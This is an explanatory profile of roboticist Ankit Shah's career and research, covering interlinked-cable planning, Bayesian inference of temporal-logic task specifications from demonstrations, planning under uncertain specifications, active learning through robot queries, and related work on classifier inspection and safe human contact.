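# Ankit Shah: from MIT's Interactive Robotics Group to robot learning research

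## Who is Ankit Shah, and how did his career run?

Ankit J. Shah is a roboticist who studies how people without programming skills can teach robots multi-step tasks. He trained as an aerospace engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then became a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University. In March 2026 he was an author on a paper from the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several other researchers publish under the same name.

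Shah works on ways for experts to teach robots directly, which he compares on his MIT home page to training a human apprentice. Usually, before a robot can take on a new job, a software engineer interviews someone who knows the job and turns the answers into code. In AFCEA's *Robots Can Learn by Playing Copycat with Humans*, an interview from his graduate-student days, Shah said that this "results in a lot of mistakes" and that sound specifications are often hard to get. *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, a research statement from late in his doctorate, describes a robot apprentice that would learn from demonstrations, spoken instructions or remote control, track how unsure it is about what the expert wants, and ask for feedback when the expert has time to give it.

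### From Bombay to MIT

According to his CV, Shah received a B.Tech. in aerospace engineering from IIT Bombay in August 2013, along with the institute's silver medal for the best academic performance in the subject. That fall he was a teaching assistant for an undergraduate control theory class at MIT, and in January 2014 he became a graduate research assistant in MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). He received an S.M. (master's degree) in aeronautics and astronautics in June 2016 and a Ph.D. in autonomous systems in September 2021. Julie Shah, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, advised him for both degrees.

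Julie Shah leads the Interactive Robotics Group, which builds robots meant to work alongside people. According to MIT CSAIL's *Interactive Robotics Group* (2017), the group designs algorithms that let robots learn a team's unwritten rules and preferences by listening to, watching and practicing with its members. The applications include assembly lines, health care, transportation and defense. In MIT Better World's *Robots at Work*, she said the aim is to combine the strengths of humans and machines to do what neither could do alone.

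### Cables in a fuselage

Ankit Shah's first research project there was about installing electrical cables in aircraft and involved no teaching. He described it in his master's thesis, *Planning for Manipulation of Interlinked Deformable Linear Objects* (2016). Thick bundles of wiring called harnesses run the length of the fuselage on both sides, and thinner wires link them at certain points. These interlinks cannot bear the weight of a harness. As Shah explains in *Manipulation planning for interlinked cables*, moving one cable without regard to the others may damage the interlinks. A large team of workers normally does the job by hand. They lay the cables on the floor, line them up with temporary fasteners, and only later close the permanent clamps. Mistakes in the first alignment surface late and take a long time to fix, so Shah wanted a mobile robot to do that step.

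Flexible cables are hard to plan for because moving one point changes the shape of the whole cable, and a planner has to predict that shape to know whether a move will stretch something. The cables are also about as long as the fuselage, so a robot arm has to regrasp them many times. The planner therefore has to make both yes-or-no choices (which clamp, which grip) and continuous ones (where exactly to hold the arm). Because the cables are interlinked, none can move independently. *Towards manipulation planning for multiple interlinked deformable linear objects* (Shah and Shah, 2016), the conference paper on which the thesis largely rests, reports that the existing literature dealt with one cable at a time.

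Shah predicted a cable's shape using the fact that a cable at rest settles where its total energy is at a minimum. He counted the energy of bending and twisting and added gravity, which the models he built on had left out. Leaving gravity out works for short, stiff cables but not for ten-meter harnesses. The numerical solver for the resulting equations tended to fail unless its starting guess was close to the answer, and the solution for a cable of a different length was not close enough.

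Shah got around this with a scaling law. A cable of length L and stiffness k takes the same shape as one of length L′ and stiffness k(L′/L)³, provided that both weigh the same per meter and the positions of their fixed ends scale with length. For example, a 5-meter cable with stiffness 0.5 takes the shape of a 1-meter cable with stiffness 0.004, enlarged five times. The stiffness scales with the cube of length because, for a given shape, bending energy is proportional to k/L and gravitational energy to L², so their ratio is proportional to k/L³. The program can therefore solve every case at a length of one meter and scale up the result.

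The planner takes a list of points on the cables and the clamp that each must reach. An arm can move, grasp a cable, clamp it or release it. The planner tries to clamp each point in order. Before accepting a move, it computes the new cable shapes and checks every interlink. If the move would pull the two ends of an interlink farther apart than its length, the planner rejects the move and looks for a nearby point on the neighboring cable that a second arm can clamp at the same time. If no such point works, the second arm holds the neighboring cable in a position that keeps the interlink slack, and the planner then has to find more points to clamp so that this arm can let go. If neither remedy works, the planner moves the point to the end of the list.

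Shah tried this in simulation with the dimensions of a real aircraft then in production: four cables of about 10 meters per side, 30 clamps per cable, 18 interlinks and two robot arms. The planner took 1,102 seconds on an ordinary Intel i7 processor to produce a complete 224-step plan in which no step stretched an interlink. The case was fairly easy, because only six of 120 attempted alignments ran into an interlink problem and the first remedy solved all six. The planner used the second remedy only in a small invented example with three cables.

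Shah acknowledged that the planner may miss a plan that exists, partly because it never puts two arms on the same cable when it resolves a conflict. He also acknowledged that its worst-case running time rises steeply as arms are added, since each extra arm raises the exponent on the number of clamping points by two. In 2018 he published a journal version, *Planning for Manipulation of Interlinked Deformable Linear Objects*, with Lotta Blumberg and Julie Shah.

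### From how to what

In the cable project, Shah could tell the planner exactly which point belonged in which clamp and that no interlinks could be taut, so the difficulty was all in reaching that state. His later work is mostly about robots that have only a partial description of the finished job, or none. He touches on this problem in his master's thesis, where he remarks that final assembly rarely has a well-defined sequence and that each worker has a preferred order.

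His standard example became setting a dinner table. He told AFCEA that he wanted a task that students already knew how to do correctly and that had the kind of ordering rules he hoped to capture. The example is also useful for introducing terms that his papers use without explanation.

A *task specification* defines what counts as doing a task correctly, not how to do it. For setting a table, it might require that every item end up in its place and that the small plate go down before the bowl that sits on it. The robot can choose whether to start with the mug or the fork.

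*Learning from demonstration* means training a robot by showing it a task instead of writing code for the task. A demonstration is easy to give but ambiguous. Someone who puts down the knife before the fork may be following a rule, or may just have picked up the knife first.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for conditions over time. Shah cites Amir Pnueli's 1977 paper on the logic of computer programs as its source. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

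| Operator | True when | At the dinner table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | the condition holds at every step from now on | the mug is never upside down |
| Eventually | the condition holds at some step, now or later | the fork reaches its place |
| Until | the first condition holds at every step before the second comes true, and the second does come true | no bowl on the table until the small plate is there |

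The last formula also fails if the small plate never arrives, because "until" requires its second condition to come true at some point. This precision makes LTL attractive, but few people who know how to lay a table or assemble a gearbox would want to write in it.

A *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the specifications the teacher might have in mind, connects the two. Suppose the only candidates are "knife before fork" and "any order", and the robot starts at even odds. If a teacher with no rule would pick the knife first half the time, one knife-first demonstration raises the probability of the rule to 2/3, and three in a row raise it to 8/9. A single fork-first demonstration rules out the rule.

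Shah gave AFCEA an example with three formulas: dinner plate before small plate, small plate before bowl, and dinner plate before bowl. None of them is the full rule, but a robot that satisfies all three, or just the first two, which imply the third, stacks the dishes in the right order. So a belief can lead to correct behavior even when the true specification is not among the candidates.

The last two terms concern how robots choose actions. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward. Its defining assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant to the next action and its reward, so earlier history can be ignored. In a *non-Markov task*, this assumption fails because success depends on the history of steps. "Knife before fork" is such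 a task if the state is just a picture of the table, because the finished table looks the same in either order. The usual fix is to add a little memory to the state, here a record of whether the knife was already down when the fork was placed. Shah showed that every planning problem of the kind he studied in his doctorate has an equivalent MDP, so existing planning methods can handle these problems.

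### Colleagues and students at MIT

His doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), covers inferring a specification, planning while it is still uncertain, and choosing what to ask the teacher next. Apart from his adviser, his closest collaborator on the first two was Shen Li, who joined the group as a research specialist in 2017 and later became a doctoral student. Li's CV lists joint papers on both subjects and a permanent dinner-table exhibit at the MIT Museum based on their 2020 planning paper. Pritish Kamath worked with them on inference. A partnership with the aerospace company Lockheed Martin applied the same method to reviewing flight missions with several aircraft.

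Shah also worked with Serena Booth and Yilun Zhou on Bayes-TrEx, which helps people understand a machine-learning model by finding example inputs that produce a chosen output. He co-wrote two papers on robot motion with Nadia Figueroa. Li led the first, in 2021, on moving safely close to people, applied to helping them get dressed. Yanwei Wang led the second, in 2022, on learning movements from demonstrations while still satisfying a temporal logic plan. In 2020 Shah was one of the HRI Pioneers, a group of student researchers chosen each year for a workshop at the main conference on human-robot interaction.

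The list of students he mentored shows the change of subject. In 2016 two MIT undergraduates worked with him on cables and other deformable objects. Blumberg, who started in May 2017, worked on both planning for deformable objects and splitting records of flight missions into segments. By spring 2018 David Amirault was designing priors over temporal logic formulas, meaning the probabilities a robot gives to each formula before seeing any demonstration.

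### Brown and the RAI Institute

Shah moved to Brown in October 2021. His CV lists Stefanie Tellex and George Konidaris as his advisers. His home page also lists Michael Littman, though the CV has no joint paper with Littman. At Brown, Shah began work on transferring learned skills to new tasks and on language. Jason Xinyu Liu, a doctoral student whom Shah mentored, was central to both. The two were joint first authors of a 2022 paper on skill transfer, written with Eric Rosen, Konidaris and Tellex. The language work led to *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), on translating natural-language commands into linear temporal logic (LTL). Ziyi Yang, another doctoral student, and two undergraduates also worked on the translation.

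Shah's CV and home page both stop in 2023, with the Brown post still current. The date of his next move comes from The Org's *Ankit Shah*, a profile on a website that collects companies' organization charts. It lists him as leaving Brown in September 2023 and starting as a research scientist at The AI Institute in October. The profile is a secondhand source and not perfectly reliable on dates. It matches the CV on when he went to Brown, but puts the start of his MIT research assistantship four months too early.

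The AI Institute, founded in 2022, is now called the RAI Institute. *Show, Don't Tell* (Akl, Avendano Arbelaez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a robot to recognize unfamiliar objects from a video of someone handling them, lists Shah's affiliation as the RAI Institute. Rosen, his co-author from Brown, is also an author. The institute's *Stefanie Tellex* profile describes her work there on navigation and skill learning. *Show, Don't Tell*, dated March 13, 2026, is the latest firm evidence of where Shah works, but he may have moved since.

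## How did his doctoral work let a robot infer a task and act on it while unsure?

Shah's doctoral work produced two methods. Bayesian specification inference works out the rules of a task from examples, and planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS) chooses actions while those rules are still uncertain. The inference method outputs a belief over LTL formulas, which PUnS takes as input.

### From demonstrations to a belief

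LTL allows endlessly many formulas, so Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), considered only those that fit a template:

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

The symbol ∧ means "and". The global part lists conditions that must hold throughout, such as keeping one's wrists away from a centerpiece. The eventual part lists steps that must get done, such as putting the fork in its place. The ordering part lists pairs of steps in which one must come before the other. Each part is a string of clauses, so finding the right formula means finding the right set of clauses. A clause can also depend on a condition, such as placing the bowl only when the menu requires it.

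The method then applies Bayes' rule to every formula φ that fits the template, given the demonstrations D:

P(φ | D) = P(φ) × P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) × P(D | φ′)

P(φ) is the prior, the probability of a formula before the robot sees any demonstrations. Shah and his co-authors defined it with a procedure that generates formulas at random. The procedure includes each possible global or eventual clause with probability 0.8. They tried three methods for generating the ordering part. The first puts all the steps in a single sequence. The second shuffles the steps and cuts the sequence at random into separate chains, with order mattering only within a chain. The third builds branching trees, in which a step must precede everything below it but not its neighbors.

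P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these demonstrations if φ is the true rule. It depends on how people move, which the robot does not know, so the method uses a stand-in that only counts clauses. If each clause is like a coin flip, a formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses, the ratio of their likelihoods is

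P(demonstration | φ₁) / P(demonstration | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

So every demonstration that satisfies an additional clause doubles the odds in the clause's favor, as in the earlier knife-and-fork example, and ten such demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024. The reasoning is that a strict rule is unlikely to keep holding by accident. The researchers gave a demonstration that breaks a formula a small likelihood instead of zero, chosen so that one violation would cancel the support of four demonstrations that comply.

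The denominator adds up the numerator for all candidate formulas, so that the probabilities sum to one. There are far too many candidates to add up directly, so the program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each formula roughly in proportion to its probability. It draws 10,000 samples and counts how often each formula turns up. On a desktop computer, this took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

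Shah points out in *Bayesian Specification Inference*, a page about the project, that several formulas may explain all the demonstrations equally well. The result is therefore a belief, since picking one formula would hide that ambiguity from the program that has to act on it.

Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses and checks only whether a demonstration satisfies the formula, but it favored simple formulas that ruled out very little. The test used a simulated world where an agent had to visit certain points and avoid threats. In a version with five points, three of which had a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. An earlier method, TempLogIn, found none of the right behaviors with three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours with five. But TempLogIn also has to work out the basic yes-or-no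 conditions, which is a harder problem.

The coin-flip assumption is still crude because people reach for the nearest object first, and the method cannot tell this habit from a rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, instead modeled how the demonstrator's actions change the world. Their method can recognize the intended task even from a failed attempt, such as when wind pushes an agent off its path, but it requires a model of the world's dynamics, which Shah's method does not need.

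### Seventy-one dinner tables

In the real-world test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces while avoiding a centerpiece. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists, and marks on the table showed where each piece belonged. The true rule was that every required piece must reach its place, no wrist may come too close to the centerpiece, and the dinner plate, small plate and bowl must go down in that order.

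The researchers measured the similarity of two formulas by dividing the number of clauses they share by the number that appear in either. They reported that the inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true one. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable in every test. The tree prior favors longer chains and added orderings that the true formula lacks.

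Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an unintended rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. All but four of the demonstrations happened to follow this order. The likelihood favors longer formulas and allows a few exceptions, so it can turn a common habit into a requirement. An unneeded ordering doesn't make the robot set the table incorrectly, but it rules out acceptable ways of setting it.

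A more basic limit is that someone must first define the propositions (yes-or-no facts such as "the fork is in its place") and write the code that detects them, even though the teacher needs no programming skills. The template is also fixed, with no clause for "either the mug or the glass" or for a deadline unless someone builds these into a proposition.

The paper opens with the example of a friend who watches a video game and can tell whether a mission succeeded long before being able to play it. In the NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer objected that the test tasks were not like this and asked for more complex ones. The objection seems fair, since most people who can tell whether a table is set correctly can also set one.

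### Scoring air-combat exercises

The work with Lockheed Martin was closer to the video-game example. Large-force exercises are mock air battles that train combat pilots. Afterward, a mission commander has to reconstruct what dozens of aircraft did and judge whether the mission met its objectives. *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions* (Craven, Oden and colleagues, 2019) describes a debriefing tool that would score a mission automatically and show the commander the result to check.

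This required learning from failures as well as successes, so *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019 manuscript; journal version 2023) added a likelihood for runs that the teacher labels unacceptable. A formula with N clauses can fail in 2^N − 1 different ways, so correctly rejecting a bad run is only weak evidence that a long formula is right. Bad runs mainly rule out formulas that would have accepted them.

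The team had no usable data from real missions, so it simulated 24 missions with 18 friendly aircraft each. These came from 12 scenario variants, nearly all of them run twice. An F-22 pilot who had served as a mission commander in the US Air Force's Red Flag exercises judged every mission on three objectives: winning air superiority, destroying the target within a time window, and losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft.

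Shah and colleagues trained on 18 missions and tested on the other six, rotating until every mission had served as a test. On held-out missions, their method's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance false alarms against misses, were 0.674 for air superiority, 0.712 for the target and 0.877 for losses. Four recurrent neural networks, a standard tool for classifying sequences, each scored 0.533, 0.533 and 0.481.

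In his research statement, Shah gives a much higher figure, over 95% agreement with the commander from 25 labelled examples. This probably comes from a separate analysis in which the method learned from all 24 missions and was then tested on the same 24. It scored 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959, about what 23, 22 and 23 correct answers would give. Craven and colleagues report a matching accuracy of .92 to .96. These results measure how well a formula fits missions it has already seen. The held-out scores, which are good but well below 95%, are the better guide to how it would do on a new mission.

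Even the held-out comparison needs some care, because the neural networks were a weak baseline. They mostly learned to give the most common answer regardless of input and did poorly on their own training data. Unless the split kept each pair of repeated variants together, some test missions also had a near-duplicate in the training set. Experts had also helped choose the propositions, and one of these, whether friendly losses had reached 25%, is almost the same as the third objective, on which the method did best.

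One advantage of the formulas is that a commander can read them. The formula for air superiority sensibly required that nobody fire on the strike aircraft and that half the enemy fighters be down before those aircraft released their weapons. The formula for destroying the target also unnecessarily required shooting down every enemy aircraft. A person can spot and question a clause like that, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

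### Acting on several rules at once

What counts as success is less obvious when the robot has a belief over many formulas instead of a single formula, because a run can satisfy some and violate others. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), which a robotics journal published in 2020, proposes four criteria. In the definitions below, s(φ) is +1 if the run satisfies φ and −1 if it does not.

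| Criterion | Score for a run | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | s(φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula | saving computation when a few formulas dominate |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ) over all formulas | formulas from different experts |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over all formulas | formulas inferred from demonstrations |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over the most probable formulas, taken in order until their total reaches 1 − δ | saving computation at a chosen risk δ |

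Shah's example of the stacked dishes, which he gave to AFCEA without probabilities, shows the difference. Suppose the belief gives 0.5 to "dinner plate before small plate", 0.3 to "small plate before bowl" and 0.2 to "dinner plate before bowl". These numbers are only for illustration. Three possible orders then score as follows, with δ = 0.2 for the chance-constrained criterion:

| Order of placement | Probability satisfied | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained |
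| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plate, small plate, bowl | 1.0 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Plate, bowl, small plate | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bowl, plate, small plate | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The most-likely criterion scores these orders equally because all of them put the dinner plate before the small plate. A robot using it could put the bowl down first and still get the highest score. The other criteria all select the correct stack, and the chance-constrained one does so even though it leaves out "dinner plate before bowl".

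Here a single order satisfies every formula. When formulas conflict, the criteria can lead to opposite behavior. In one of the paper's test cases, two formulas with a combined probability of 0.2 forbid an agent from visiting a certain corner of a map, while one with probability 0.8 requires it. Under maximum coverage the agent avoids the corner because more formulas forbid the visit than require it, while under minimum regret it goes there because the formula requiring the visit is more probable. Counting formulas might be reasonable if each came from a different expert, but it makes little sense when they are all guesses about what one teacher meant.

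### Turning the belief into a planning problem

All four scores depend on the history of the run, so the MDP's state includes a record of what each formula still requires. If the small plate goes down first, "dinner plate before small plate" has failed, "small plate before bowl" has succeeded, and "dinner plate before bowl" is still open. The planner needs only this record and the physical state of the table. The reward stays at zero until every formula has reached its final status, and then equals the score under the chosen criterion.

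In the worst case, the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of formulas. But many combinations can never occur because the formulas overlap, so the program starts from the initial record and lists only the records that some sequence of events can reach. In a small example with two formulas, this cut 12 combinations to five.

For the dinner table, Shah and colleagues used the belief inferred from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas and produced 3,025 reachable records. Eight objects, each in place or not, give 256 table states. Combining these with the records gave the full problem 774,400 states. Each additional object would double the number of table states, even without new rules about it.

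The planner used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Placing a fork changes the table in the same way whatever the formulas still require, so the program could use one simulated placement to update its estimates for all 3,025 records at once. It learned faster and more consistently when it did this.

### The robot sets the table

The program learned in simulation, where each attempted placement succeeded 80% of the time. It then controlled a UR10, an industrial robot arm, by deciding which object to place next. Engineers had designed the arm's movements in advance. For each of four versions of the planner, the researchers recorded 20 runs on the robot and 20,000 in simulation:

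| Criterion | Formulas used | Reachable records | Ordering errors on the robot (of 20) | Ordering errors in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

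Public accounts of the error rate differ. MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* reported six mistakes in 20,000 simulated tries, or 0.03%, while Shah's research statement put the rate at about 0.01%. The paper reports three mistakes for minimum regret, or 0.015%, which fits Shah's rounded figure. It doesn't report six mistakes for any of the four planners.

The most-likely planner failed about half the time because its formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. The true formula was in the belief but ranked only fourth. The planner with δ = 0.3 used only the top three formulas, which excluded the true one, yet it broke the order in just 13 of 20,000 runs. Shah's argument that several incomplete rules can together produce the right behavior therefore also holds for rules inferred from real demonstrations, at least on this task.

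The minimum-regret planner's caution made it less flexible. It used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders for placing the eight objects, probably because it also tries to satisfy the unneeded rules in its 25 formulas. The chance-constrained planners found more than twice as many orders and had a much smaller planning problem to solve, but they made a few more errors. That tradeoff seems better for setting a dinner table, though perhaps not for a job where one mistake is serious.

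The robot could also work around a missing object. If the fork was out of sight, the robot placed everything else and added the fork once it reappeared. Shah told MIT News that a robot without this flexibility "would get stuck" waiting for the fork.

The arm made no errors in 20 runs, but with so few runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The simulation gives a far tighter estimate, but only of how often the planner picks a valid order in the simulated world where it trained. It does not cover dropped plates or camera errors in locating the bowl.

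Shah told AFCEA that PUnS was "only the specification part" and that planning quickly for such tasks was still a challenge for robotics, with no strong guarantee that a robot could finish a given task within a certain time. Experts also had no good way yet to correct the robot's behavior except by giving it more demonstrations.

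## How can a teacher correct the robot, and what did Shah say trust requires?

More demonstrations do not always correct a mistaken rule. A robot that has wrongly learned to place the fork before the spoon, as in the dinner-table test, could instead put the spoon down first and ask whether the result was acceptable. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) presents a method based on this idea, and the last part of Ankit Shah's doctoral thesis builds on it. The method is a form of active learning, in which the robot chooses the question or trial from which it will learn the most.

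### Choosing what to ask

The teacher first gives two demonstrations, and the robot uses them to compute a belief over LTL formulas. The robot then finds the complete run of the task whose acceptability it is least sure of, performs it, and asks the teacher for a yes or no on whether it was acceptable. It updates its belief with the answer and can then ask again.

The search reuses the minimum-regret score from PUnS, here called R: the probability of the formulas a run satisfies minus that of the formulas it violates. The probability that the teacher will accept the run is therefore

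P(acceptable) = (1 + R) / 2

This is closest to one half when R is closest to zero. The program checks every way a run can end, picks the one with the score nearest zero, and plans a route to it using new rewards: +1 for reaching that ending, 0 for steps along the way, and −1 for anything else.

The paper gives an example with a fork, a plate and a bowl. Formulas A and B both forbid the fork and require the bowl. Formula A, with probability 0.3, also requires the plate to be placed before the bowl. Formula B, with probability 0.7, doesn't mention the plate.

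| Run | Formula A | Formula B | Score R | P(acceptable) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plate, then bowl | satisfied | satisfied | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bowl alone | violated | satisfied | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Any run that includes the fork | violated | violated | −1.0 | 0.0 |

A robot that only tries to satisfy its belief will always put down the plate, which is needlessly rigid if the teacher cares only about the bowl. The robot can check this by placing the bowl alone and asking the teacher whether that is acceptable. A yes favors B and a no favors A. It would learn nothing from the other two runs, because both formulas predict the same answer for them.

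The method assumes that the teacher never misjudges a run. Even then, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so three answers can distinguish among at most eight equally likely formulas. Each answer also covers the whole run, so a teacher who says no cannot point to the step that was wrong.

### Questions against demonstrations

Shah and his co-authors tested the method in the simulated world from the earlier inference work, with up to five points to visit and five threats to avoid. Every trial began with two demonstrations of a new, randomly chosen true formula. The robot then got one to six further examples of a single kind: runs it had chosen as queries, runs made of random actions, or more demonstrations. The teacher judged the chosen and random runs. They ran 200 trials for each number of further examples.

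The chosen queries led to beliefs closest to the true formula, and their advantage grew with the number of examples. Demonstrations alone made the robot about as confident but less accurate. The researchers suggest that repetition was the cause, since the method counts each copy of a demonstration as new evidence.

In his research statement, Shah describes a much larger gap. Active learning identified the true specification with near certainty after eight executions, while learning from demonstrations alone struggled to match that with as many as 50. The 2020 paper compares the methods only up to eight executions each, so the figure for 50 probably comes from a separate experiment.

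How well demonstrations work also depends on who gives them. A *pedagogical* teacher chooses examples for what they will teach the robot. Someone who knows the cutlery can go down in any order might place the fork first in one demonstration and last in the next. A non-pedagogical teacher just performs the task correctly in their usual way.

In his thesis, Shah extended the method so that the robot also chooses whether to ask for a demonstration or an assessment, based on which it expects will refine its belief more. He tried several measures of how informative an input would be and simulated teachers who were more or less selective about their examples. With this choice, the robot still converged on the true specification when the teacher was not selective about examples.

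Shah reports in his research statement that people trained a robot through demonstrations alone more effectively than a simulated teacher did. He took this as evidence that people behave differently when teaching a task than when just doing it. The simulations may therefore overstate how much the robot gains by asking questions. He also found that the best way to train the robot depended on the task.

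### Twenty-seven teachers

In the first phase of the user study, Shah and colleagues recruited 18 people to teach a robot arm in person, but hardware failures cut short three sessions. In the second phase, after COVID-19 restrictions prevented in-person studies, 12 more people took part by video and gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely. Eleven of the 27 who finished had some experience with robots or automated systems.

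Task 1 required five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl placed in that order. Task 2 required the dinner plate and then the bowl, with the small plate forbidden and the fork and knife optional. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three queries. The robot then performed the task three times as a test, and none of the 81 test runs produced an incorrect table.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
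| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 21 (15 in person, 6 remote) | 6 (all remote) |
| Most probable formula was exactly right | 14 | 2 |
| Most probable formula was off by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Most probable formula was further off | 3 | 2 |
| Median similarity of the belief to the true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The perfect test record is weaker evidence than it sounds. A robot that just repeated the order of one of its two demonstrations would also have set the table correctly every time. The study had no comparison group of teachers who gave five demonstrations and answered no questions, so it cannot show that the questions helped. Even without these problems, 27 successes out of 27 are compatible with a failure rate of about 10% among teachers.

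The inferred formulas are a better test because they show whether the robot learned which parts of a demonstration matter. By that measure, Task 1 went fairly well. Questions should be most useful in Task 2, since a single demonstration cannot show that a fork is optional. But only six people tried Task 2, and the robot's top formula was exactly right for two of them.

The study shows that people can complete the whole process in five executions, in person or over video. Shah concluded in his research statement that active learning for complex tasks in settings such as manufacturing was viable in the near future. That seems optimistic, because the task involved five objects, and engineers had already programmed the grasping and placing and defined what counted as "in place".

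### Seeing what a system has learned

Those built-in definitions matter because the teacher may not share them. Shah argued in the research statement that a robot's abstractions, the concepts it uses to divide up a task, should match its teacher's. He also argued that the robot should be able to answer questions such as when it considers a bowl to be in the right place. He called Bayes-TrEx an initial approach to this problem. It is one of three related papers from his MIT years on which he was third author.

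People usually inspect a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) by checking its results on a fixed test set, which may contain few of the cases where it behaves strangely. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searches for realistic inputs that produce a chosen output, such as 99% confidence in a wrong answer or an even split between two categories. Inputs that give exactly the chosen confidence are too rare for a random search to find, so the method accepts those that come close. To keep the images realistic, it draws them from a hand-written description of possible scenes or from a separate neural network trained to generate them.

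In one generated scene of cubes and cylinders, a classifier was 97.1% confident that it saw a sphere. When the researchers removed one small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%. In a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, only 12 images were ambiguous to a digit classifier, and they covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous examples for 38 pairs.

It also raised doubts about a technique for adapting a classifier to a new kind of image. The technique improved overall accuracy from 61% to 71%, but on images where the classifiers were highly confident, the adapted classifier was right 72% of the time and the original 80%. The researchers checked only 100 such images for each classifier, so this difference could be due to chance.

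Bayes-TrEx works only when a fairly small set of numbers can describe the images. Booth and colleagues left robot control to future work. They also warned that people might develop "inordinate trust" in a model if the search finds no bad examples, since failing to find a defect does not prove the model has none.

A person may also want to know why two groups of plans differ, such as those of two competing systems. Kim, Muise and colleagues look for LTL formulas that the plans in one group satisfy and those in the other violate in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (2019). Unlike Shah's specification inference, their method favors shorter formulas, which are easier to read. It also tolerates a few plans that don't fit the formula.

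The researchers tested it on problems from six standard planning domains, with 20 plans in each group. In under five seconds, it found formulas that separated the groups with average accuracies of 94% to 100%. An earlier exact method often found nothing within five minutes. When the researchers moved a quarter of the plans into the wrong group, the formulas still separated the original groups with over 90% accuracy.

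They also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had divided into 16 successes and eight failures at winning air superiority. It produced ten formulas, each of which classified 23 of the 24 exercises correctly, an accuracy of 0.96. One formula was that friendly losses stayed below 25% and nobody fired on the strike aircraft. The expert found the formulas consistent with his or her view of the objective, but the method could not express the expert's full rule because it cannot mix different types of clause in one formula. It can also produce too many explanations to read, with an average of 114.5 per case in one set of planning problems. Choosing a small, useful subset remained an open problem.

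### Safe contact with people

A robot can have the right specification and still hurt someone while carrying it out. The obvious precaution is to avoid all contact, but a robot that is unsure where a person will move may then freeze. For some tasks avoidance is close to impossible, such as pulling a sleeve over someone's arm. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, therefore count a motion as safe if it either avoids a collision or keeps the impact of any collision below a set limit. They measure the possible impact as

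Ω = (1 + e) × |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where v and m are the velocities and masses of the robot and the human, and e describes how much they bounce apart. Contact is gentle when the robot and the arm move at nearly the same velocity.

The planner learns a model of the person's movements that includes how uncertain each prediction is. For every step, it computes a range of likely hand velocities and a region that should contain the person's hand. The robot must either stay outside the region or move so that no velocity in the range would cause a harmful impact. Every plan ends with the robot at rest, so the robot can finish the old plan and stop if the planner cannot find a new one.

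Li and colleagues proved that this keeps the person safe with a chosen high probability for as long as the robot runs. The proof assumes that the person's movements follow a smooth, deterministic pattern and that a stationary robot is always safe. In the experiments, they used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires, because the theoretical ranges made the robot too cautious to finish its tasks. The formal guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the experiments.

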